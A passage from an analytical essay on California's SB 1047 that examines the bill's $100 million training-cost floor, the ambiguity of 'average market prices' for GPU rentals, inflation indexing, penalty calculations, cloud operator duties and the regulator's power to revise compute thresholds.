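Most of the uncertainty in the clause came from the word "average". The bill did not specify which providers, chips or contract lengths the average should include, or whether to use advertised prices or the prices customers paid.

The choice of average can change whether the bill covers a model. An index of H100 rentals at smaller specialist clouds stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A run just above 10^26 operations, in 8-bit arithmetic at 39.5 percent utilisation, costs about $97 million at the index price and $125 million at the median advertised price. Under the original $100 million floor, a developer using the index price would have been exempt.

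Prices vary even more between individual providers. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s from $1.49 an hour at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure, and prepaid blocks at Amazon for $5.97. Some of the cheapest offers would have been useless for a large run. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* found chips for $1 to $2 an hour in August 2024, but only in small clusters rented for days or weeks.

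Contract length also affects the price. A training run may last four months, but the best rates go to customers who commit for years. The *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimated the rent for GPT-4's final training run at roughly $60 million, assuming the customer would commit to the hardware for much longer than the run. A developer with a five-year contract could argue that the relevant market price was the one for similar contracts. The state could answer that "average market prices" meant the average across the whole market, including customers who had paid more for flexibility.

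Advertised prices are the easiest to collect, but SemiAnalysis warns that they may differ from what customers pay. Most of the rental market runs on privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Weighting an average by the amount of computing sold would bring it closer to those contract prices, whereas a simple average of price lists would be closer to the price of short rentals, which few developers of large models use.

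A more basic problem with averaging across chips is that they differ in speed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, in late November 2026. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so an average of their hourly prices means little unless it also accounts for speed. Under one reading of the clause, the developer finds the average price of the chips it plans to use and multiplies it by the hours. All the calculations above use this method, which fits how clouds sell computing.

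The bill measured the "quantity of computing power" in operations, so it could also be read as pricing each operation separately. A developer would multiply its total operations by the average market price of an operation across all chips. Every developer would then face the same effective threshold on a given day, and a poorly run cluster would no longer make a model more likely to be covered. But someone would have to decide on a typical number format and utilisation for the whole market. Utilisation can differ even between providers renting the same chip. SemiAnalysis found that an older H100 service at Google's cloud delivered 10 percent lower utilisation than average for one common size of model.

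The clause was still workable despite these problems. By 2026 SemiAnalysis was publishing a weighted average rental price for each of three Nvidia chips, using data from large and small clouds, marketplaces and surveys of contract prices. A developer that used such an index and recorded its reasoning would have had a good defence. For a run at two or three times the effective threshold, most of these choices would not have changed whether it was covered. They would have mattered for runs near the floor, where a developer also had the most to gain from choosing the lowest average it could defend.

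### Salaries, data and failed runs

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (19 June 2024), Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, argued that nobody had a clear definition of training cost. He asked whether it covered buying data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback and the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. He feared that small teams would struggle with such questions while large companies used their lawyers to shape the answers.

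The 5 June text had already excluded data and salaries, because the clause priced only computing power. This leaves out much of what a model costs. The *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimated the total cost of GPT-4 at half a billion dollars, about eight times its estimate for renting the hardware for the final run.

To train a model with human feedback, developers pay people to rate its responses, then adjust its weights to produce more of what the raters preferred. The raters' wages did not count toward the training cost. The natural reading does count the computing used to adjust the weights, since that is a form of training. But the enrolled bill distinguished "initial training" from fine-tuning without specifying which category covered a developer's further training of its own model.

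Earlier runs that produced other models did not count either, since the test applied to the computing used to train one model. Small experiments with separate models were excluded for the same reason, even if the developer learned from them how to train the large one. When a run for the same model breaks down, the developer usually restarts from the last saved copy of the weights and loses the work done since then. The bill did not specify whether the computing for that lost work counted as "used" to train the model.

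Clark's allowance for bugs and failures, which took his H100 estimate from $69 million to $104 million, shows how much this could matter. It can mean three different things under the bill:

| What the extra cost represents | Operations that count | Cost that counts | Result for a successful run just above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work, if it counts | 1.5 × 10^26 | $104 million | Covered |
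| Lost work, if it does not count | 10^26 | $69 million | Exempt |
| Rented chips standing idle during repairs, if the idle hours count | 10^26 | $104 million | Covered |

The lost work in the first row raises both the compute and cost totals, because the two tests had to use the same quantity of computing. A developer could not reasonably have included failed attempts in one test and left them out of the other. Idle time has the same effect as lower utilisation and raises only the cost.

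The bill's text in June did not make clear whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's model had to add the original training to its own total, so Midha's question about base models was fair. The August amendments added a separate test for fine-tuning, based only on the cost of the computing used for it, at rates from when the fine-tuning began.

### Companies that own their chips

Google, Meta and other large developers train many of their models on chips they own, so they pay no rent for those runs. The clause priced their computing at what a cloud customer would have paid for it, so a run would be assigned the same cost whether the developer rented or owned the chips.

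The market price of a training run could differ a lot from the owner's real costs. Latent Space estimated that an H100 in a data centre costs $50,000 or more to set up and maintain. If an owner spread $50,000 over five years of constant use, each hour would cost $1.14, and 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would cost about $80 million. At the mid-2024 rental price of $2.35 an hour, the same operations would cost $165 million. The bill used the market price, so an owner could not get under the $100 million floor by building cheaply, writing off its chips over more years or paying for them out of another budget.

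The rule also applied to discounted and donated computing. If a cloud company gave a university computing worth $120 million at average market prices, and the university used it for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the model would be covered even though the university had paid nothing. Conversely, if a startup paid $110 million for computing with a market value of $90 million, its model would be exempt.

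A company using chips of its own design would have had more trouble finding a price if no cloud provider rented them out. It would have had to estimate from the price of a comparable chip, and the bill gave no method for doing so. Google's in-house chips do have a market price, because Google rents them to cloud customers.

### Penalties based on the same measure

The enrolled bill also tied the limits on civil penalties to the market value of the computing used to train the model. The Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of that value for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. These penalties were to apply from 2026 to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

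maximum penalty = 0.10 × market value of the training compute (first violation)

maximum penalty = 0.30 × market value of the training compute (later violations)

For a model trained with $250 million worth of compute, the limits were $25 million and $75 million. Under the original cost floor, the limit for a first violation was always above $10 million for a newly trained model.

Until 5 June, the percentages had applied to the whole cost of developing the model except labour. The change made the penalties much smaller. GPT-4 was far below the compute threshold, but its figures illustrate the difference. If $100 million of its estimated $500 million cost was labour, the limit for a first violation would have been $40 million under the old rule and $6 million, or ten percent of the $60 million rent, under the new one. Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomed the new base as a way to avoid "Hollywood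 Accounting", the practice of film studios that arrange their books so that a successful film shows little profit. A developer can dispute which expenses belong to one model more easily than how many chips it ran and for how long.

The penalty clause kept the phrase "at the time of training" after the definition had changed to "at the start of training". It also omitted the definition's reference to the developer's reasonable assessment, so the court would presumably have calculated the cost itself. One run could therefore have had two official costs. If its computing was worth $170 million at the starting price and $200 million at the average price over the whole run, whether the bill applied would have depended on the first figure, and the penalty limit of $20 million would have been based on the second. The mismatch was probably an oversight and would have mattered little, because the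 court could choose any amount up to the limit.

### What cloud operators had to look for

Companies that rented out large clusters would also have had to apply the definition. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill would have required the operator to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the computers the customer was using. The 5 June text used "deploy" instead of "train" in the assessment of the customer's intent. The committee changed the word to "train", which matched the amount of computing that triggered these duties.

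The cost floor gave operators a simple first filter for models trained from scratch. A customer renting less than $100 million of computing at average prices could not train a covered model from scratch on that rental alone. But under the enrolled bill, a customer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Operators could therefore rule out both routes on cost alone only if the rental was worth $10 million or less.

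For larger rentals, the operator had to estimate the number of operations. Suppose a customer rented 16,000 H100s for six months, or about 70 million GPU-hours, worth $165 million at $2.35 an hour. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could perform about 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 8-bit. At 34 percent, they could perform only 8.5 × 10^25 in 16-bit. The operator might not know the number format or the utilisation, but its duty depended on whether the resources "would be sufficient", so it was safer to assume that the customer would use the chips efficiently.

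An operator could also miss a covered run entirely if the developer split its training between two clouds, since the run might stay below the threshold at each and neither operator would see the total. Penalties for operators were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations, regardless of the cost of the computing. On a $165 million contract, a $50,000 penalty is about 0.03 percent of the price.

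## The inflation adjustment and the changing price of compute

The $100 million floor would have stayed at that figure only until the end of 2025. From 1 January 2026, the enrolled bill that the California Legislature passed raised or lowered it once a year with the California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers, which tracks what city households in the state pay for things like food, rent and petrol. Each adjustment used the change in the annual index for the year ending the previous 31 December:

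new floor = old floor × index for the year just ended ÷ index for the year before

The result then went to the nearest $100.

### The floor in 2026

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026) gives an average of 341.951 for 2024 and 352.508 for 2025, on a scale where prices in 1982–84 equal 100. That is a rise of about 3.1 percent. If Newsom had signed the bill, the floor for 2026 would have been

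$100,000,000 × 352.508 ÷ 341.951 = $103,087,284, or $103,087,300 after rounding

In June 2026 the index stood at 364.969, 3.4 percent above June 2025. If the full-year average for 2026 rises by as much, the floor for 2027 will be about $106.6 million.

A developer could also have read "the change in the annual" index as the change from one December to the next. The December figures, 344.295 and 355.343, give a floor of $103,208,900. Using the yearly averages is the more natural reading because "annual" comes directly before the name of the index. The two readings differ by only $121,600.

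Nobody could have done either calculation on 1 January. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the December 2025 prices on 13 January, in *Consumer Price Indexes Pacific Cities and U. S. City Average* (2026). A developer starting a run worth $103 million in the first week of the year would have had to guess whether it exceeded the new floor. The Bureau also had no October 2025 figures, because federal funding had lapsed, but the state still published an average for the year.

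The first adjustment would have covered only the change from 2024 to 2025, so the floor would never have accounted for earlier inflation. *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2025)* (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2025), an earlier edition of the state's table, lists a 2023 average of 331.804, which means prices rose 3.1 percent from 2023 to 2024. If the floor had also been adjusted for that rise in January 2025, it would have been about $106.2 million in 2026.

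This seems a small loss, because Wiener chose the $100 million figure in mid-2024, when most of that inflation had already happened. The index for June 2024 was within 0.3 percent of the year's average. The time lag matters about as much, since by June 2026 prices were already 3.5 percent above the 2025 average used to set the 2026 floor.

### Rounding to the nearest $100

Rounding to the nearest $100 could change the floor by at most $50, or about one part in two million. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 25,000 H100s costs $100 to run every six seconds.

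The training cost compared with the threshold was far less exact. An 8-bit run just above 10^26 operations cost $97 million or $125 million in October 2026, depending on which average rental price the developer used, a difference of 280,000 times the $100 rounding unit. A developer who planned a 16-bit run at 40 percent utilisation but achieved 34 percent would have underestimated the cost by about $29 million at a rental price of $2.35 an hour.

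Even the full adjustment for 2026 was small compared with recent changes in H100 prices. It exempted only runs worth between $100 million and $103.1 million. For that 8-bit run, at 39.5 percent utilisation, this range corresponds to an H100 price between about $2.81 and $2.90 an hour. SemiAnalysis had reported that one-year contract prices rose by 65 cents between October 2025 and March 2026.

The $100 rounding was probably standard wording, not chosen with computing in mind. The same sentence would also have raised the $500 million damage threshold in the bill's definition of a critical harm to $515,436,400 in 2026.

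### One "dollar amount" or two

The inflation clause adjusted "the dollar amount in this subdivision". When the clause first appeared, in the California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024, the subdivision contained only one amount, $100 million, and this was still true in the text of 3 July. The version that reached the governor also contained a $10 million cost test for fine-tuned models in the same subdivision, but the clause still used the singular "amount".

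A court would probably have adjusted both the $100 million and the $10 million for inflation. Courts commonly read a singular noun as including the plural, and nothing in the clause limits the adjustment to the $100 million. A lawyer who wanted the $10 million to stay fixed could have argued that the legislature used the plural when it meant more than one figure, as in the otherwise identical clause in the definition of critical harm, which adjusts "the dollar amounts". But the singular was correct when the drafters wrote it, so the contrast looks like an accident of later editing.

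The bill's instruction that courts construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes" would not have helped much. Its stated purposes included both avoiding severe risks, which favours a lower floor, and keeping AI development open to startups, which favours a higher one.

Adjusting the fine-tuning figure for inflation would have made little difference at first. The figure for 2026 would have been $10,308,700 with the adjustment and $10,000,000 without it. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, the adjusted figure would have been $13.4 million.

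Other dollar figures had no inflation adjustment under any reading of the bill. The next subdivision, which defined the copies and modified versions of a covered model, repeated the $10 million figure without an inflation clause, so the two figures could have diverged. The fixed penalties for cloud operators and auditors would have lost value to inflation every year.

The bill also didn't specify which year's floor applied to an existing model. A model trained in 2025 with $102 million worth of computing would have been above that year's floor but below the 2026 floor. If the current year's floor applied, the model would have dropped out of the definition in January 2026, and the yearly audits and compliance statements would have ended even though the model hadn't changed. With 3 percent annual inflation, a $110 million model would have dropped out at the fourth adjustment.

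The floor in effect when a model's training started probably applied to it permanently, because the bill also used that day's prices to calculate the cost of the computing. But the text does not settle this, and a developer with an older model whose cost was near the floor would have had a reason to dispute it.

### The duty to publish the adjusted figure

The 5 June text required the Frontier Model Division to publish the adjusted amounts every year from 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept this duty in its June amendments, as did the 3 July text, which corrected the duty's cross-references to match the renumbered definitions.

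The enrolled bill does not require anyone to publish the inflation-adjusted amounts. That duty probably disappeared in August, when Wiener's amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an account from one of the bill's sponsors, lists the three responsibilities that moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The list does not include publishing the adjusted amounts.

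Developers and cloud operators would therefore have had to calculate the floor themselves from the state's index. The arithmetic is simple, but an official figure would have settled whether to use yearly averages or December prices, and probably the question about the $10 million too. The calculation would have added little work for a developer that already had to estimate the market value of its own training run.

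### Constant purchasing power, changing compute

Consumer-price indexing kept the floor's ordinary purchasing power roughly constant, but not the amount of computing it could buy, because the price of an operation can fall while household prices rise.

The drafters could have tied the floor to the price of computing instead, but then the cost test would have turned into a second compute threshold. Let *N* be the operations in a run, *P*₀ the price of one operation when the floor was set and *P* the price when training starts. The run costs *N* × *P*, and the indexed floor is $100 million × *P* ÷ *P*₀. The run exceeds the floor when

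*N* × *P* > $100 million × *P* ÷ *P*₀

The current price *P* cancels out, which leaves

*N* > $100 million ÷ *P*₀

A cost floor that followed the price of computing would amount to a fixed number of operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at the start, such a floor would always duplicate the compute threshold. For the cost test to add anything, the floor could not follow that price, so the effective threshold had to drift somewhat as the price changed.

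With consumer-price indexing, the number of operations that the floor buys after *t* years is

($100 million ÷ *P*₀) × ((1 + *i*) ÷ (1 + *r*))^*t*

where *i* is yearly inflation and *r* is the yearly change in the price of an operation, which is negative when the price falls. Above 10^26, this number is the effective threshold, and it grows whenever consumer prices rise faster than the price of an operation.

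Suppose 10^26 operations initially cost $100 million, inflation is 3 percent a year, and the price of an operation falls by 30 percent a year. The compute threshold stays at 10^26.

| Year | Cost floor | Cost of 10^26 operations | Effective threshold | Effective threshold without indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100.0 million | $100.0 million | 1.00 × 10^26 | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $103.0 million | $70.0 million | 1.47 × 10^26 | 1.43 × 10^26 |
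| 2 | $106.1 million | $49.0 million | 2.17 × 10^26 | 2.04 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $109.3 million | $34.3 million | 3.19 × 10^26 | 2.92 × 10^26 |

The effective threshold more than triples in three years, and almost all of the increase comes from cheaper computing.

In the second example, rental prices rise by 20 percent a year and developers keep using the same chips in the same way, so the price of an operation rises at the same rate. Inflation is again 3 percent. At the start, 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so the cost floor sets the effective threshold.

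| Year | Cost floor | Cost of 10^26 operations | Effective threshold | Effective threshold without indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100.0 million | $70.0 million | 1.43 × 10^26 | 1.43 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $103.0 million | $84.0 million | 1.23 × 10^26 | 1.19 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $106.1 million | $100.8 million | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $109.3 million | $121.0 million | 1.00 × 10^26 | 1.00 × 10^26 |

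Here, rising compute prices lower the effective threshold each year, so the bill covers more runs, until the threshold reaches 10^26 operations. By the third year, an amount equal to the cost floor buys only 9 × 10^25 operations, but a run of that size is still exempt because it is below the compute threshold. The effective threshold can therefore never fall below the compute threshold, but falling prices can raise it without limit.

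A higher hourly rent does not always mean a higher price per operation. If a new chip costs twice as much to rent but performs 2.5 times as many operations per hour, each operation is 20 percent cheaper. A developer that switched to the new chip could move from the second example towards the first, even in a year when every rental price rose.

### Small firms and lost coverage

The case for indexing is that inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar figure. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, $100 million is worth about $74 million in original dollars, so without the clause the bill would have reached companies with smaller real budgets. Wiener had promised not to cover startups, and an automatic adjustment would have helped keep that promise without the legislature having to revisit the number.

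The inflation adjustment also fitted supporters' description of the dollar figures as limits that officials could not tamper with. The Assembly committee assured critics that the $100 million threshold "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". Taken literally, this was wrong, because the text attached to the committee's analysis changed the figure every January. But the change followed a formula that left nobody any discretion, and critics were presumably concerned about discretion.

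The case against indexing is that legislatures usually index a dollar figure because the things it measures get more expensive, whereas computing has tended to get cheaper per operation. Mowshowitz expected the cost floor to weaken the bill over time for this reason, and indexing would have added to this effect. In the third year of the first example, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the compute threshold, costs $102.9 million. A fixed $100 million floor would cover that run, but the indexed floor exempts it.

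The objection is correct that the inflation adjustment raised the effective threshold, but the adjustment was a minor cause of the lost coverage. Deleting it would have lowered the threshold in that year from 3.19 × 10^26 to 2.92 × 10^26. After ten years at the same rates, the threshold would be about 4.8 × 10^27 with indexing and 3.5 × 10^27 without it. A legislature worried about lost coverage would have had to lower the floor itself or give someone the power to do so.

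The benefit to small firms was modest for the same reason. While computing was getting cheaper, the falling price did far more than indexing to keep a given training run outside the bill's scope. Indexing mattered more when rental prices held steady or rose, as they did for H100s in the winter of 2025–26. Even then, it let a developer near the cost floor spend only about $3 million more each year without being covered.

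## June 2024: an agency may revise the compute figure but not the dollar figure

Under the text of 5 June 2024, only the legislature could have changed the compute threshold or the cost floor. Two weeks later, an Assembly committee amended the bill to let its proposed regulator change the compute threshold, but kept the cost floor in the statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes statutory definitions, which a legislature enacts, from regulatory definitions, which an agency issues. From 2027, SB 1047's definition of a covered model would have combined the two.

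### The committee's amendments

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed the change in its analysis for the hearing on 18 June. It passed the bill unanimously, according to Tech Policy Press, and the amended text appeared on 20 June. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Frontier Model Division would have had to issue regulations setting the compute threshold for new models, which would have stayed at 10^26 operations until then. The regulations would also have set the amount of fine-tuning that turned a copy of a covered model into a new covered model with its own responsible developer, which would have been 3 × 10^25 operations until 2027.

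The 5 June text had asked the Division only for guidance, including on the benchmarks for the limited duty exemption. The committee abolished that exemption in the same set of amendments, which made the compute threshold more important. A developer with a harmless model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations could no longer claim an exemption for that model alone and would have had to wait for the Division to raise the threshold for everyone.

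### Why the committee wanted a movable compute figure

The committee thought that 10^26 could prove too high or too low. The most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that, and the committee considered it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. But better training data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, and the committee noted that the European Union had set its comparable threshold at that level. It was also possible that models trained with 10^26 operations would prove completely harmless. In five years, it might make no sense to test them rigorously when models of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 operations existed, and the extra work could overwhelm the Division.

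The EU's lower compute threshold is weak evidence about danger, since it shows only where other legislators drew the line. The EU's approach better supports letting an agency revise the figure. In doing so, California would have followed both the EU and President Biden's executive order. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds and mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The executive order, the source of the 10^26 figure, likewise let the Commerce Department adjust its threshold, according to Inside Global Tech.

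The committee saw a more serious problem in the fine-tuning figure. If a company fine-tuned a covered model with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer stayed responsible for the result. That developer would have had to guarantee that the model would stay safe after further training with almost a third of the original compute, and the committee doubted that anyone could. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times fewer. The committee wanted the Division to be able to revise the figure once there was evidence of how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

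### The final mechanism

In August, amendments removed the Division from the bill and gave its power over the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency. The table compares the bill's 3 July text with the enrolled version.

| | Text of 3 July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the regulations | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency |
| What the regulations update | The definition of a covered model | The two compute thresholds in that definition |
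| Models the definition should reach | Those posing "the greatest risk" of critical harms | Those posing "significant risk" of critical harms |
| Role of the Board of Frontier Models | Five members, who supervise the Division | Nine members, who must approve each regulation |
| If no regulation exists by 1 January 2027 | 10^26 stays in force | 10^26 stays in force |

The California Legislature's enrolled bill required thresholds that reflected "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". The agency also had to consider similar thresholds in federal law and guidance, and how much compute had gone into covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to take input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies.

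The item about dangerous models was oddly narrow. It mentioned only covered models, so it would have excluded a finding that a model of 10^25 operations was dangerous, even though the committee was worried about that possibility. The 5 June text had also asked the Division to consider the compute behind models without hazardous capabilities, but the committee's rewrite dropped them. The agency could still have learned about smaller dangerous models and harmless ones from the scientific literature or public comments, so these omissions probably would have made little difference.

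The change from "greatest" to "significant" risk matters more. "Greatest" ranks models against each other, so the Division could have raised the threshold as larger models appeared, even if the models this exempted were still dangerous. Whether a risk is "significant" doesn't depend on what other models exist. If models trained with 10^26 operations still posed a significant risk in 2030, the agency would have had no good reason to raise the threshold above them, even if many 10^28 models existed by then.

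The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry seat could not have gone to anyone who owned shares in a leading AI developer. Members were not to take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them, so a governor could have replaced a majority of the board.

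The 10^26 figure stayed in force until there was a regulation, so the definition would still have a number even if the agency was slow or half the board's seats were empty. The drafting was slightly loose, because the old figure lasted until the agency "adopted" a regulation, while the regulation took effect only after the board approved it. In theory this left a gap, during which a court would almost certainly have applied 10^26.

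As with the cost floor, the bill didn't specify whether a new compute threshold applied to existing models. Suppose a developer used $113 million worth of computing in 2026 for a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, and the agency lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in 2027. It would be too late for the developer to write a safety protocol before training, but it could start paying for yearly audits. Here too, applying the threshold in force on the first day of the run makes more sense.

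### Why the dollar figure stayed fixed

The committee's analysis mentions the fixed dollar figure twice. In discussing the amendments, the committee described the Division's discretion as "considerably constrained", partly because the Division has no power over the cost floor. The committee also assured critics, in the summary at the front, that only "future legislative action" could change the figure.

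Supporters gave small developers similar assurances. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, told the committee that it took steps towards "leveling the playing field for academics and startups". In the July letter that tied the cost floor to startups, Wiener said the adjustable compute threshold would let the bill adapt "as we learn more about AI safety and risk". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the August text, states twice that the agency cannot change the monetary thresholds. Foley & Lardner told businesses that the training cost was "the key figure to pay attention to" and noted that the statute fixed it.

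None of these documents explains why the agency could revise the compute figure but not the dollar figure. The most likely reason is that the cost floor was a promise to startups. Wiener had announced it to reassure them less than three weeks before the hearing, and an agency with the power to cut it to $20 million could have broken that promise without a vote. This is an inference, but it fits the timing and the way supporters talked about the figure.

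Expertise can only partly explain why an agency could revise the compute threshold but not the cost floor. The threshold was arguably a technical question for experts, and the floor a political decision about who should bear the burden. But computing prices can change within months, and an agency could follow them much more easily than a legislature could. If expertise had been the main consideration, the cost floor would have been at least as good a candidate for yearly revision.

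The committee could have protected startups by letting the Division raise the dollar floor but not lower it. Perhaps it ruled out increases to stop a regulator friendly to industry from weakening the bill, or perhaps nobody considered the option. But the fixed floor didn't prevent such weakening, because the Division could have exempted the same models by raising the compute threshold.

### What the agency could have changed

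The effective threshold would still have been the higher of the compute threshold and the number of operations that $100 million buys. With H100s at $2 an hour, 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. At that price, the agency's choices would have had these effects:

| Compute threshold set by the agency | Effective threshold | Cost of a run at the effective threshold |
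|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | $100 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | $100 million |
| 10^26 (no change) | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | $420 million |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | $1.4 billion |

By lowering the compute threshold, the agency could have added only runs that cost between $100 million and $140 million. A regulation that set the figure at 7 × 10^25 would have covered the same models as one that set it at 10^25. Raising the compute threshold would always have raised the effective threshold by the same proportion. Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the compute threshold could take models out of the bill that would otherwise have been covered, "but not the reverse".

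A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100 GPU-hours and costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. It would cost more than $100 million only if an H100 rented for more than $14 an hour, about twice Microsoft Azure's listed price in October 2026. Inefficient training would not have raised the cost to $100 million either, because even at the mid-2024 on-demand price of $3.90 an hour and 34 percent utilisation, $100 million buys 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

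So the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations, but at $2 an hour, the $100 million floor would still have limited the bill to models with at least seven times that much compute. The committee's first reason for a movable threshold was that models of 10^25 operations might become dangerous, yet the agency could not have extended the bill to cover them. It could have raised the threshold to exempt models of 10^26 operations if they proved harmless, so for models trained from scratch, its power was mostly to narrow the bill.

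Cheaper computing would have reduced the agency's power further. Once $100 million bought more than 10^26 operations, lowering the compute threshold would have had no effect. On Clark's assumptions, $100 million already bought 1.44 × 10^26 operations of 8-bit training, so raising the threshold would also have had no effect on such training until it passed that figure.

### The committee's warning about the floor

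The committee saw part of this problem, warning that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations might fall below $100 million and that such models might be broadly capable of causing critical harms. In that case, the committee wrote, the cost floor "may need to be updated through legislative action".

Suppose 10^26 operations cost $50 million. The $100 million floor then makes the effective threshold 2 × 10^26 operations. Now suppose testers find that a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone build a biological weapon. Even if the agency lowered the compute threshold to zero, the developer would still have none of the bill's duties.

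By Clark's estimate for 8-bit training, the cost may already have fallen, although the committee treated the fall as a future possibility. But in June 2024 there was no evidence that models of this size were dangerous.

To change the floor, the legislature would have had to pass a new bill by majority vote in both houses, then either get the governor's approval or override a veto. SB 1047 took almost seven months to pass, and then Newsom vetoed it. The enrolled bill did not require the agency to warn the legislature if the floor began to exempt dangerous models. Legislators could have used a short, inexpensive yearly report on computing prices to decide when to act.

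### Was the agency's discretion unchecked?

In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the Division's power over the thresholds, which gave the agency "far too much unchecked discretion". The firm feared the Division would use this power to regulate more and more startups.

Taken literally, the claim about guardrails was wrong. The 3 July text already specified the criteria and the evidence to be weighed, and it required the agency to seek outside input. The letter cited only the definition of a covered model, which didn't include these requirements but referred to the section of the Government Code that did. California's ordinary rulemaking procedure would also have required public notice, a comment period and review by a separate state office.

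The criteria may not have constrained the Division much. They set no highest or lowest figure and no limit on how far a threshold could move in one year. They also directed the Division to standards that disagreed, since the federal figure was 10^26 and the EU's was 10^25, so it could have defended any number between the two. But for models trained from scratch, the cost floor made most of that range irrelevant. If a startup trained its own model with less than $100 million worth of computing, no regulation the Division could issue would have covered that model.

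Startups that fine-tuned other companies' models had more reason to worry. The July text had no cost test for fine-tuning, as the letter pointed out, so the Division could have lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning as far as the evidence supported. The committee had just cited evidence that a tiny amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. For a model with a trillion weights, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, which is less than one GPU-hour on an H100 and costs about $2. If the Division had set the threshold there, a startup that did this much fine-tuning could have become the responsible developer of a covered model.

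No sensible regulator would have gone that far, because it would have moved responsibility from a few large companies to thousands of their customers. But a smaller reduction was plausible, and only the criteria protected startups from it. The August amendments fixed this by adding a $10 million cost test for fine-tuning, which the agency also could not change.

The letter also claimed that the Division could "otherwise amend" the definition. The July wording gave this some support, because it required the Division to update "the definition" and listed two thresholds the new version had to contain, without ruling out other changes. But the statutory definition for 2027 onwards still included the $100 million, so a regulation that dropped it would have contradicted the law. The enrolled bill removed the doubt by limiting the updates to the two thresholds.

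The committee had recognised the underlying concern before a16z raised it. Its June amendments let the Division both decide which companies the bill covered and accredit the auditors who would check them. The committee created the board to oversee these combined powers, with members from several backgrounds to keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias". The July text gave the board only "direct supervision" of the Division. The explicit requirement that the board approve each regulation came later.

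The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), submitted as comments on a later California policy report, is a useful standard for judging the final version. Its recommendations include predictable reviews, set procedures, a competent body with enough resources, and limits on the range of possible updates. The enrolled bill had the reviews and the procedures. It is more doubtful that the agency would have had enough resources, because the July text let the Division charge fees to cover its costs and the enrolled bill gave the agency no such power.

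The enrolled bill's cost floor kept the agency from extending the law to cheaper models, but apart from the criteria and the board, nothing stopped it from setting a compute threshold so high that no model exceeded it. The governor appoints the agency's head and would have appointed most of the board, so a governor who disliked the law could have tried to keep it from applying to any model this way. The agency therefore had more freedom to narrow the law, which a16z would have welcomed, than to broaden it.

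In 2025, after the veto, Wiener carried a narrower bill, SB 53, which at one stage let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. An analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee lists the removal of that power among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Under California Legislature's *California § 22757.14* (2025), part of the resulting law, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, using almost the same criteria as SB 1047. Its recommendations can cover both the dollar figure and the compute figure, but only the legislature can change them.

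## August 2024: a $10 million test for fine-tuned models

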